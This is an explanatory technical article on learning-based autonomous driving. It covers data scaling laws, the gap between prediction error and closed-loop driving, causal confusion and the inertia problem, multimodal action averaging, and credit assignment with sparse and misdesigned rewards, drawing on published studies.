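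NVIDIA researchers used between 16 and 8,192 hours, recorded in more than ten countries. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how far the end of a predicted three-second path lay from where the human driver went. If the largest error in their series counts as 1 and $x$ is in hours, their fit is

$$E(x) = 1.358\,x^{-0.396} + 0.543$$

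The exponent is larger than Zheng and colleagues', but it applies only to the part of the error above the floor. At 8,192 hours, the formula gives an error of 0.581, of which 0.543 is the floor. Any amount of additional data would therefore reduce the error by less than 7 percent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000, and 5 percent about 273,000.

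Even these figures may be optimistic. Fitted to the smaller datasets, the formula predicted that 4,793 hours of driving would reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours. But the error floor depends partly on the network. With an image-processing part about twice the size, the network needed roughly 3,000 hours to match the smaller network's best result.

These are all open-loop results, and the closed-loop results were worse. Naumann and colleagues let their networks drive on two simulated highways with little traffic. The average distance before the car left the drivable area grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, or 36 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour. A further 32-fold increase in data made the paths more accurate but didn't keep the car on the road any longer.

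Rare events can't explain this, since hardly anything happens on a nearly empty highway. Naumann and colleagues altered the training images to match the simulator's because they suspected the two looked too different. Neither this nor enlarging the planning part of the network helped. They attribute the failure partly to covariate shift and recommend adding recovery examples. NVIDIA's own PilotNet, which was trained on shifted images, completed much longer highway drives. This supports their advice, though the tests were too different for a direct comparison.

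Zheng and colleagues ran their closed-loop test on 100 drives in simulated copies of real places. Scores for efficiency and for following the route rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that by then the remaining errors in the path were too small to affect safety in most situations. The open-loop and closed-loop tests were also run under different conditions, which may account for some of the gap between their results.

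Performance can level off very early. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a behaviour-cloned policy on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public data. The policy's closed-loop results approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving.

### Two studies where driving kept improving

The largest dataset gave a more hopeful result. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles and cut into 541 million overlapping examples. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of eight road users at once from a description of the road and the objects on it. They looked for the network size and number of examples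 that made the best use of a given amount of computation, $C$. The best network size grew in proportion to $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples in proportion to $C^{0.44}$, so ten times the computation calls for a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples.

Those two exponents describe how to divide the computation, not how fast the error falls. The open-loop loss fell toward a floor, following a power law. To test closed-loop driving, Baniodeh and colleagues gave the networks a route to follow, trained them briefly on this task, and ran 30-second simulations. They counted a run as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell as computation grew.

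The two kinds of result improved together here, but not necessarily at the same rate. Baniodeh and colleagues fit similar curves to both, though they warn that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop driving.

Several differences might explain why Waymo's failures kept falling while NVIDIA's driving distance did not keep improving. Waymo's networks received detected objects instead of camera images, and they were made larger as the data grew. They also chose from a fixed list of small movements, which Baniodeh and colleagues suspect may limit compounding errors. Every tenth of a second, the policy generated 128 possible paths and followed one close to their average, with an adjustment for progress, so a single odd prediction had little influence. The studies don't show which difference mattered most.

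Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, isolated one possible cause. In the CARLA simulator, they compared a planner that outputs a single answer with a diffusion policy that outputs driving plans, training both on five sets of recordings, each about twice the size of the last. The single-answer planner did slightly better on small sets but improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planner kept improving by about the same amount with each doubling, up to the largest set. More data doesn't stop a single answer from falling between two good choices, as with the box in the road.

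The best diffusion planner succeeded on 72.7 percent of 220 test routes, and it learned to make way for an emergency vehicle only with the larger training set. Holtz and colleagues used no rewards, but they went beyond plain behaviour cloning by randomly moving the cameras' viewpoint during training so that the car would learn to recover from its errors. Their training routes also contained far more unusual situations than ordinary driving does, and because the expert was a program, they could record as many of those situations as they wanted.

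### A thousand examples of a rare event

On real roads, unusual situations come at their own pace. If an event occurs once per million miles, recording 1,000 examples takes on average

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ miles.}$$

An event that occurs once per million miles would appear five or six times in Baniodeh and colleagues' 5.6 million miles of driving. Collecting a thousand examples would take about a billion miles, or 180 times as much driving. At the average speed in their data, 12.5 miles per hour, a thousand cars driving day and night would need about nine years to cover that distance. If the event occurs only once per ten million miles, there is a 57 percent chance that their dataset contains no examples.

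This also explains why each improvement takes more data than the last. Suppose a policy's failures are split equally among four events that occur once per 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 miles, and that it needs 1,000 examples of an event to handle it. A million miles of data removes the first quarter of the failures. Removing the second quarter takes 10 million miles in total, the third takes 100 million, and the last takes a billion. A billion miles of recordings contain a million examples of the most common event, nearly all of them redundant.

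Real events don't fall into such neat groups, and some need fewer than 1,000 examples because they resemble something more common. But the data are lopsided. In Naumann and colleagues' recordings, 91.8 percent of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2 percent was turns and 3 percent was lane changes. The part of the error that more data could remove fell more slowly for lane changes than for lane keeping.

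Jeon and colleagues looked for the effects of this imbalance inside trained networks. They fitted simple classifiers to predict, from a network's internal values, where each nearby vehicle would be a few seconds later. Networks trained on more data became better at ignoring distant vehicles. In near-collisions, however, information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late to help. Removing other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier, also made the policies drive worse. This suggests that the policies had partly learned to rely on traffic that was irrelevant to the right action.

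Adding examples of a specific situation reduces error there with far less new data than collecting more of everything. Zheng and colleagues kept a training set at 2 million demonstrations but increased the number that showed a car moving from a side road to a main road from 643 to 2,569. This cut the open-loop error in that situation by 22.8 percent. If their overall scaling law applied to this situation, the same improvement would take about four times as much data of all kinds, or roughly 6 million more demonstrations, instead of 1,926 well-chosen ones.

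Someone still has to find those 1,926 examples, and other people's driving is one extra source. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on the road users that Waymo's cars had observed, ten observed miles improved predictions of how Waymo's own drivers would drive as much as two to three miles of demonstration did. A car passes many other drivers in a day, and some of them get into trouble that a trained safety driver would avoid.

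Another source is synthetic data. *DriveZero* (2026), whose training also uses rewards, reports higher scores after adding simulated examples from outside the usual range of driving. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns driving videos of unusual events into the views that a car with several cameras would have recorded. In closed-loop simulations of 53 rare events, training on these generated views raised a policy's average score from 0.534 to 0.748, with no collisions. Training on real multi-camera recordings raised it only slightly more, to 0.764.

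## Driving tests in the CARLA simulator: good predictions, poor driving

Developers usually first test a new dataset or network by measuring prediction error on held-out recordings, because this open-loop test is quick and endangers nobody. In the CARLA simulator, researchers can also let the same networks drive and compare their driving with their prediction error. Prediction error is a poor guide to how well a network drives, and compounding error is only part of the reason. A network can also crash because it bases its actions on the wrong part of its input, or because it averages several good actions into a bad one.

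### Forecasting driving from prediction error

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks that differed in size, loss function and training data. The training data ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and predicted only the steering angle. An expert program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian set the throttle and brake.

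The researchers tested each network at several stages of its training, giving each version 25 drives in a town and weather it had not trained on. They then dropped the half of the versions with the largest prediction errors and, for the rest, calculated the correlation between prediction error and the share of drives that reached their destination. The table omits the minus signs from the correlations, so 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

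| Measure of steering error | Recordings used for the open-loop test | Correlation with driving success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Forward camera, with disturbances to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice among left, straight and right | Forward camera | 0.65 |
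| Error larger than a set fraction of the expert's angle | Forward camera | 0.64 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The usual test, squared error on forward images from the expert's own path, accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in driving success. Adding images from the side cameras raised this to 59 percent. A camera pointing 30 degrees to the left records roughly the view from a badly turned car, so the improvement suggests that covariate shift causes a good part of the mismatch between prediction and driving.

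Averages also leave out the timing of errors. A network that alternates between steering one degree too far left and one degree too far right has the same average squared error as one that always steers one degree too far left, but the first wobbles around the correct path while the second drives off the road. Codevilla and colleagues tried adding up the errors over several consecutive decisions, but were surprised to find that this predicted driving success no better than the plain absolute error.

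In the clearest example, two networks predicted the expert's steering about equally well, but one completed most of its drives while the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The crashing network's predictions included a large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average error. Across 12 sets of networks, the one with the lowest squared error was the best driver in only six.

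Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison under harder conditions. They tested 82 versions of a newer network, which controlled speed as well as steering, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Their main closed-loop measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The correlation with driving performance was now only 0.22 for the left-straight-right error and 0.56 for the relative error.

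Their own measure weights the error by how uncertain the network is, which they estimate by running it several times on the same input with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. This raised the correlation to 0.69, or to 0.80 when they compared the outputs of several different networks instead. However, they also tuned how the measure combines its components. On longer routes with a small real car, plain action error tracked the driving score better than their measure did.

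### The car that stops and never restarts

These correlations don't show why the networks crashed. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, built a benchmark called NoCrash to measure how networks cope with other road users. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination within a time limit and without a collision. The start and end points are the same at all three traffic levels. Their best behaviour-cloned network, trained on ten hours of an expert program's driving, had these success rates:

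| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The policy completed 90 percent of its drives in the new town when the streets were empty. The routes were the same in dense traffic, and a policy that steadily drifted out of its lane would have failed on them in the empty town too, so most of the failures in dense traffic probably had to do with other road users. The policy still matched or beat every rival method in all six conditions, including two methods that trained with extra labels. The completion rates overstate how lawfully it drove, because running a red light didn't end a drive.

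Some drives failed without a collision because the car stopped, for instance at a red light, and never set off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*.

Suppose a recorded car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, at ten decisions a second. The expert stays put for 299 decisions and presses the throttle at the last one. The speed is zero at all 300, so a network that has learned "if the speed is zero, stay still" is right 299 times without using the traffic light. In an open-loop test, the recording moves on whatever the network outputs, so the network is wrong only briefly. In a closed-loop test, the network drives the car, so the speed remains zero and the network keeps the car still until time runs out.

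In this failure, the car repeats a wrong decision because that decision leaves the input that led to it unchanged. One mistake ruins the rest of the drive, as with compounding error, but the error does not grow, and the car is exactly where the expert would have stopped.

Codevilla and colleagues compared networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The network trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions, and the share of drives that ended with the car stopped increased with the amount of data. All the recordings came from one small town, so the extra hours added little variety.

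A network that receives only a single image needs the car's speed to determine whether to accelerate or brake, so removing the speed input would cause a different problem. The team kept the input and also trained the network to predict the speed from the image. The image-processing part then has to detect visual cues such as a clear road or a green light, and the controller depends less on the speed reading. In the new town, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent without traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

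Success also depended heavily on chance. The team trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They estimated the variation in success at 23 percent in the empty town and 42 percent in dense traffic. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced these figures to 4 and 38 percent. One run produced a policy that often hit the cars in front, and another produced one that often stopped for no reason. If two methods are each trained only once, a ten-point difference between them in dense traffic may therefore be due to luck.

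### The brake light on the dashboard

The stopped car is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a network treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well, because the other brakes only when the light is already on.

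Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 decisions, and the expert brakes for ten pedestrians, each time for ten decisions in a row. At each decision, the light shows whether the brake was on at the previous one. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong at the first decision of each braking period, when the light is still off, and at the first decision afterwards, when it is still on. That makes 20 errors, or 98 percent agreement with the expert. A network that responds to pedestrians but misjudges 3 percent of the images agrees only 97 percent of the time, so training favours the rule. On the road, only the policy's own braking can switch the light on, so a car following the rule brakes for none of the ten pedestrians.

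Held-out recordings don't reveal the mistake, because the light accompanies braking there too. An experiment would. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the expert would brake no more often than usual. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ means setting a value from outside,

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.1.$$

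The expert brakes at 90 of the 100 decisions where the light is on, which gives the 0.9. The 0.1 is the expert's overall braking rate.

de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input of networks for simple control tasks and Atari games. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those with the extra input performed worse, or needed many more demonstrations to perform as well. In the game Pong, they even had a lower prediction error than the networks that scored higher.

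They also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks on overhead images from the video game *GTA V*. Adding the car's past positions to the input lowered the prediction error from 0.989 to 0.834. But the average distance driven fell from 269 to 145, interventions rose from 1.3 to 2.9, and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. All three driving measures got worse, though the collision counts varied widely.

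### How causal confusion and covariate shift feed each other

In the brake-light example, the policy makes its first mistake in a state that the recordings contain. The expert met a pedestrian ten times while the brake light was off and braked every time. The mistake therefore comes from relying on the wrong input, not from unfamiliar surroundings. With ordinary covariate shift, a network may use the right inputs and still steer badly because it has never seen the road from its current angle.

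If the car stayed in the expert's states, relying on the light would cause only 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. But a car that fails to brake gets closer to the pedestrian with the light still off, a combination that the expert never produced. The rule is wrong in every such state, so each failure to brake leads to another. Causal confusion thus moves the car away from the expert's states, and this shift makes a rule that was rarely wrong cause a collision.

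Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the networks could observe everything relevant, so they could in principle have learned to ignore the previous action. With unlimited data covering every combination of pedestrian and light, plain behaviour cloning would learn to brake for the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame limited data or a network too simple to represent the expert's policy.

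They accept the causal explanation when the real cause is hidden. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a hazard on the road makes the expert brake, and braking switches on the brake light. If the expert can see the hazard but the camera can't, the light may be the best available predictor of braking, and more recordings from the same camera won't correct the policy.

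The two explanations call for different remedies. Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to find which states the policy reaches, then correct the training for the difference between those states and the expert's, without consulting the expert again. A standard correction is to give more weight to recorded examples from states that the policy reaches more often than the expert did. In the brake-light example, the ten decisions with a pedestrian and no light could be given ten times their normal weight. The light rule's weighted errors would then rise from 20 to 110, while those of the network that responds to pedestrians would rise only from 30 to about 33, so training would now favour that network. This correction works only if the recordings contain at least a few such decisions.

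De Haan and colleagues instead look for the inputs that the policy should ignore. They train one network with random selections of its inputs masked, then run it with different selections and use the total score of each run to work out which inputs to keep. Thirty inputs allow about a billion selections, so they assume that each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, and estimate those amounts from the runs. Tens of runs were enough on two simple control tasks. Random masking alone, which ChauffeurNet had used on its trail of past positions, helped less. They did not test their method on driving.

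### Passing on the left or on the right

A network can use the right inputs in a familiar state and still fail if that state allows several good actions, as with the box in the road that half the drivers pass on each side. An uneven split causes trouble too. If a share $p$ of the drivers steer five degrees left, counted as $-5$, and the rest steer five degrees right, the angle with the smallest average squared error is

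$$a^* = -5p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 10p.$$

If 70 percent go left, the network steers two degrees left, which no driver did, and that may not be enough to miss the box. With absolute error, the best answer is the median, here the majority's five degrees left, but with an even split every angle between the drivers' two choices is equally good.

Route commands solve the problem at junctions, but someone has to supply reliable ones. A command such as "turn left at the next junction" also leaves open which side of a box to pass on.

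The alternative is a policy that outputs a distribution of actions and samples one. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) compared ordinary squared-error cloning with a diffusion policy and with their own variant. To train a diffusion policy, they add random noise to the expert's action and have the network predict the noise. Because the policy starts from random numbers when it drives, it can turn left one time and right another.

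Their variant adds a second output during training, which predicts the expert's action directly from the same image features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ is the squared error of the direct prediction, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ is the squared error of the predicted noise, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The direct prediction helps the network learn useful features. Machado and Antonelo remove that output after training, so it never averages the actions the car carries out.

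All three methods were tested on Claw, a task in which the network picks a point on any one of several toys in an image. In CARLA, the policies received an overhead map, sometimes with the planned route drawn on it. For runs without the route, distances are in the simulator's own units.

| Test | Squared-error cloning | Diffusion policy | Diffusion-2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw: average distance from the nearest toy | 4.02 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
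| CARLA with a route: share of the time limit driven without an infraction | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| CARLA without a route, training town: average distance | 125 | 52 | 305 |
| CARLA without a route, new town: average distance | 71 | 166 | 384 |

Claw gives the clearest evidence that averaging does harm, because a point between two toys misses both. The driving results are less clear. In the training town, with no route given, the plain diffusion policy drove less than half as far as squared-error cloning, so representing several actions was not enough to drive well. This may be because a policy that draws a new action at every decision can begin a left turn and then draw a right turn.

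The distances come from each method's best stage of training, with only two training runs per method and five drives from the same starting point. The maps showed no other road users, and the evidence that Diffusion-2BC chose different routes comes from selected drives. Diffusion-2BC was also slow, taking 32 seconds to make 100 decisions on a consumer graphics card, compared with five seconds for squared-error cloning.

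### Thirty-degree jolts and hours on an empty road

Two CARLA studies seem to contradict each other about whether a cloned policy can recover from its errors. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024) deliberately disturbed a cloned policy's steering, and the car crashed. Kieto reports hours of driving without a collision.

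| | Popov and colleagues | Kieto |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two camera images, speed, the planned path drawn as a map, and a memory of earlier states and actions | Five frames of camera and laser data, speed and acceleration, and 25 lane-centre points from the simulator's map |
| Demonstrations | About 17 hours, in pieces of 1.2 seconds | 3.3 hours, mostly in pieces of 30 seconds |
| Routes | One CARLA town for the comparison | Training routes, held-out routes and a town with no recordings |
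| Traffic | Lights, vehicles and pedestrians in the main tests | None |
| Deliberate disturbances | Steering forced to 30 degrees for 0.3 seconds, several times | None |
| Measure | Share of routes completed without a crash, plus individual disturbance drives | The author's observation, without a log |
| Result for the cloned policy | 30 percent without a crash; failed after the second disturbance in the drive shown | Hours without a collision |

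The disturbances went far beyond anything in Kieto's recordings, which began at most 25 centimetres and three degrees off course. If the command instantly turns the front wheels by 30 degrees, a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase moving at 5 metres per second turns by about 17 degrees in 0.3 seconds. Kieto saw the policy leave the road and return, but did not count how often it succeeded.

The empty roads removed other causes of failure. The autopilot that supplied Kieto's demonstrations ignored traffic lights and signs, so the network had little chance to learn from the recordings that a stationary car tends to stay stationary. The policy also didn't have to choose a side on which to pass another car.

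Both policies received the path ahead, so route information alone can't explain the difference. But Popov and colleagues' network also received its previous action, while Kieto's did not. Spencer and colleagues warn about this input, so some of the network's failures could come from causal confusion. Popov and colleagues attribute the failures to covariate shift, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

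Their remedy was a *world model*, a network that predicts the car's next internal state from its past states and actions. During training, the policy acts in these predicted states and learns actions that lead back to states like those in the demonstrations. In the same town, this policy completed 80 percent of routes without a crash and recovered from every disturbance on the route where the cloned policy failed. This shows that some failures could be avoided without new expert labels, though the two policies also differed in whether training sampled the internal states at random.

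The evidence that more data would not solve the problem is weaker. In a footnote, Popov and colleagues write that "in our experience" about ten times more data did not solve it for behaviour cloning, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible for more recordings of the same careful expert, but it doesn't apply to recordings that include recoveries.

Kieto's results don't show how far off course a cloned policy can be and still recover. Kieto proposed a test to measure this but had not yet run it. The car would start one to three metres from the lane centre and up to 30 degrees off the correct heading. It would count as recovered if it came within half a metre and five degrees of the correct path in five seconds, without a collision, and stayed there for one second.

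## Learning from how a drive ended: sparse rewards and credit assignment

In Kieto's proposed test, a program only has to record whether the car got back on course, so nobody needs to judge individual steering angles. Such results are easy to collect, since a simulator registers every crash and, on a real road, the safety driver's takeover marks a failure. If nobody can label each action, one could label them all by the result, counting every action in a successful drive as right and every action before a crash as wrong.

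Suppose the car in the one-minute drive leaves the road at decision 580 because it entered a bend too fast at decision 550. Labelling decisions by the result marks the 549 sound ones before the bend as wrong. It also marks the 30 or so that followed as wrong, though the policy may have steered as well as anyone could at that speed. The opposite error occurs when a driver looks away for three seconds and no cyclist happens to come out from behind a hedge, because all 30 careless decisions are then labelled right. Working out which actions caused a result is called *credit assignment*.

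A *reward* is a number that scores one step of a drive, and the drive's *return* is the sum of its rewards. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) defines two rewards for following a lane in a simulator. The sparse reward is 1 at the last step if the drive ends within two metres of the goal without a collision, and 0 otherwise. The dense reward subtracts points at each step for distance from the lane centre and for pointing the wrong way, with further penalties for leaving the lane and for collisions.

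### Supervised learning with a weight on every drive

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected return. If $\tau$ is a whole drive and $G(\tau)$ its return, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, G(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The expected return is the sum, over all possible drives, of each drive's probability times its return. Changing the weights $\theta$ changes only the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected return can be written as an average over drives the policy makes. The probability of a drive is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns this product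 into a sum, and the world's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. We can therefore estimate the gradient without a model of the tyres or the other drivers.

Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss moves the weights in this same direction, but without the factor $G(\tau)$. A drive with a return of 1 therefore has the same effect as a demonstration, while a drive with a return of −1 pushes the policy away from every action taken in it. Policy-gradient training is thus supervised learning in which the policy's own actions are the labels, weighted by the final result. It avoids covariate shift because the training states come from the policy's own drives, but every change to the policy requires new drives.

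### How many drives it takes to find a mistake

Labelling each decision by the drive's result does not bias this formula. Sound decisions that get blamed in failed drives also get praised in successful ones, and over enough drives the praise and blame average out to each decision's real effect.

Suppose a policy enters a certain junction a little too fast in half of all drives, and this raises the risk of a crash from 10 to 12 percent. With $n$ drives, each group contains $n/2$, and the standard error of the difference between their crash rates is

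$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{n/2} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{n/2}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.391}{n}}$$

The true difference of 0.02 equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 3,900, or 65 hours of one-minute drives. Even then, the measured difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time.

The general rule for two equal groups is $n = 16\sigma^2/d^2$, where $d$ is the effect on the return and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the return within a group. Detecting a choice that raises the crash risk from 10 to only 10.2 percent takes about 363,000 drives. Learning also gets harder as driving improves, because crashes become rarer. If crashes are a hundred times rarer and the same mistake raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, finding it takes about 440,000 drives. Simulators such as GIGAFLOW can supply this many drives, but a single real car can't.

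The same drives can provide evidence about every decision at once, but some of that evidence will be misleading. Suppose the other 599 decisions in the drive are independent, evenly split choices that have no effect on crashes. About 27 of them will still show an apparent effect of at least two standard errors by chance. *SpikeCredit* (2026) similarly describes how many step-by-step explanations fit the same final result, so useful behaviour is hard to tell from coincidence.

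### Luck that looks like skill

A simpler method is to clone only the drives with the best results, but it has a flaw that more data cannot fix.

Suppose that in each of 1,000 recorded drives, the driver is behind a slow lorry approaching a blind bend. In 500 drives the driver overtakes, and 450 of these arrive a minute early while 50 crash. In the other 500 the driver waits behind the lorry and arrives on time. The fastest 45 percent of drives are the 450 successful overtakes, so a policy cloned from them always overtakes and crashes one time in ten. Selecting the fastest 45 percent of a million recordings with the same proportions would produce the same policy.

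If a crash is as bad as losing 100 minutes, overtaking is worth $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 100 = -9.1$ minutes on average, while waiting is worth zero. Given enough drives, training with a policy gradient would teach the driver to wait, because it also uses the 50 crashes.

*Return-conditioned supervised learning* is a more refined version. The network trains on all the drives, with each drive's return as an extra input, and on the road the engineers set this input to a high value. *RvS* (2021) places these methods in a common framework, reinforcement learning via supervised learning; the best known is the Decision Transformer. According to Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, a flexible enough network with unlimited data learns

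$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the recorded drivers' probability of taking action $a$, and $g$ is the return the engineers ask for. For overtaking and an early arrival, this gives $0.5 \times 0.9 / 0.45 = 1$, so the policy always overtakes. The formula depends on how often an action led to the desired return, and ignores what happened the rest of the time.

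In this example the engineers could ask for an arrival on time, and the policy would wait. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another case in which no target makes the policy choose the better action reliably. With one choice of their constants, a good action succeeds 90 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent, but the recorded drivers chose the good one only 10 percent of the time and the bad one otherwise. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so a policy asked for success picks each half the time and succeeds in 50 percent of drives. The recorded drivers succeeded in 18 percent, and always choosing the good action would succeed in 90 percent.

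The method provably comes close to the best policy if the same action in the same state nearly always has the same result, the data contain enough drives with the target return, and the engineers choose the right target. Predictable results alone are not enough. If a driver handles each of 20 junctions well half the time, only about one drive in a million goes well throughout, and a method that learns from whole drives may need that rare drive in its data. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps can combine one driver's good roundabout with another's good motorway exit.

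In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) list driving among tasks where chance matters, either because the world is random or because the sensors miss part of it. They trained a Decision Transformer on a small gambling game in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other two give random rewards. The model's best average return was −0.02.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts drives into groups that reflect the driver's actions but not chance events. One network is trained to predict the next state from a drive's group, and another adjusts the grouping to make this prediction fail while keeping the driver's actions predictable. ESPER then replaces each drive's return with its group's average. On the blind bend, all the overtaking drives would ideally form one group with an average return of −9.1, and a policy given the highest return as its target would wait. ESPER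 reached the maximum of 1 in the gambling game. In Connect Four against an opponent that moves partly at random, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the Decision Transformer.

### Giving each decision its own score

Policy gradients avoid this trap, so their main problem is noise. Most remedies replace the drive's total with a separate weight for each decision.

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the weight at step $t$ needs to include only the rewards from that step onward, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. If the car clips a kerb at decision 100, the penalty doesn't count against decision 101. Programs usually multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a crash 100 decisions later counts for 13 percent of its full value. Discounting reduces noise, but it also makes it harder to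 learn which much earlier decisions caused a crash. When the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is 1, counting only later rewards changes nothing.

Another step is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, such as the average return, and use $G_t - b$ as the weight. If a success in the junction example scores 1 and a crash 0, the plain formula makes every action in 89 percent of drives more likely, and the better choice gains only slightly more than the worse one. Finding the difference takes about 35,600 drives. Scoring a success as 0 and a crash as −1 carries the same information but takes only about 4,400. With the average return as the baseline, either scale takes about 3,900. This matches the earlier figure because comparing two crash rates subtracts the average automatically. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up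 to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every action's weight has no effect on average.

A baseline can also vary with the state. A *value function* $V(s)$ is a network's estimate of the return still to come from state $s$, and it allows a score for a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Let a completed drive earn a reward of 1 and take $\gamma = 1$, so that $V$ is the estimated chance of finishing. In the drive that ends at decision 580, $V$ might stay at 0.95 until the car enters the bend too fast at decision 550, then drop to 0.40. That decision scores −0.55, and those just before it score zero. If the tyres lose their grip at decision 575, $V$ falls to zero and that step scores −0.40. In the 40 percent of such drives where the tyres hold, the same step scores 0.60, so the effect of luck averages to zero over many drives.

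The network has to learn $V$ from the same rare results. In the simplest method, which Pardo, Horswill and Smart describe in their lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, each step moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new one:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The first crash lowers only the value of the last state before it. The next drive through that state lowers the value of the state before, and over repeated drives the lower values spread back to the bend. If the estimated values are wrong, decisions get the wrong credit. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) examines how this happens over long distances. The true value never decreases along the best route to a goal, but in a large simulated maze with a sparse reward, the estimated values along expert routes went up and down, and more so on longer routes.

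Dense rewards shorten the time between an action and its score. Suppose a steering choice moves the car 20 centimetres within a second, and everything else that affects its position has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. By the rule above, 16 drives are enough to see the effect. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dense rewards also helped return-conditioned learning. In a simple navigation task, the method worked well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal but poorly when the only reward came at the goal.

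### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

A dense reward usually measures something correlated with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre, and training can increase the reward while making the driving worse. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used rewards to train drivers. At least 13 included rewards for behaviour that usually helps, not only for results. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

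"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares the returns that nine reward functions give to two drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher return. For example, the reward in the original CARLA paper adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision with the maximum damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns none.

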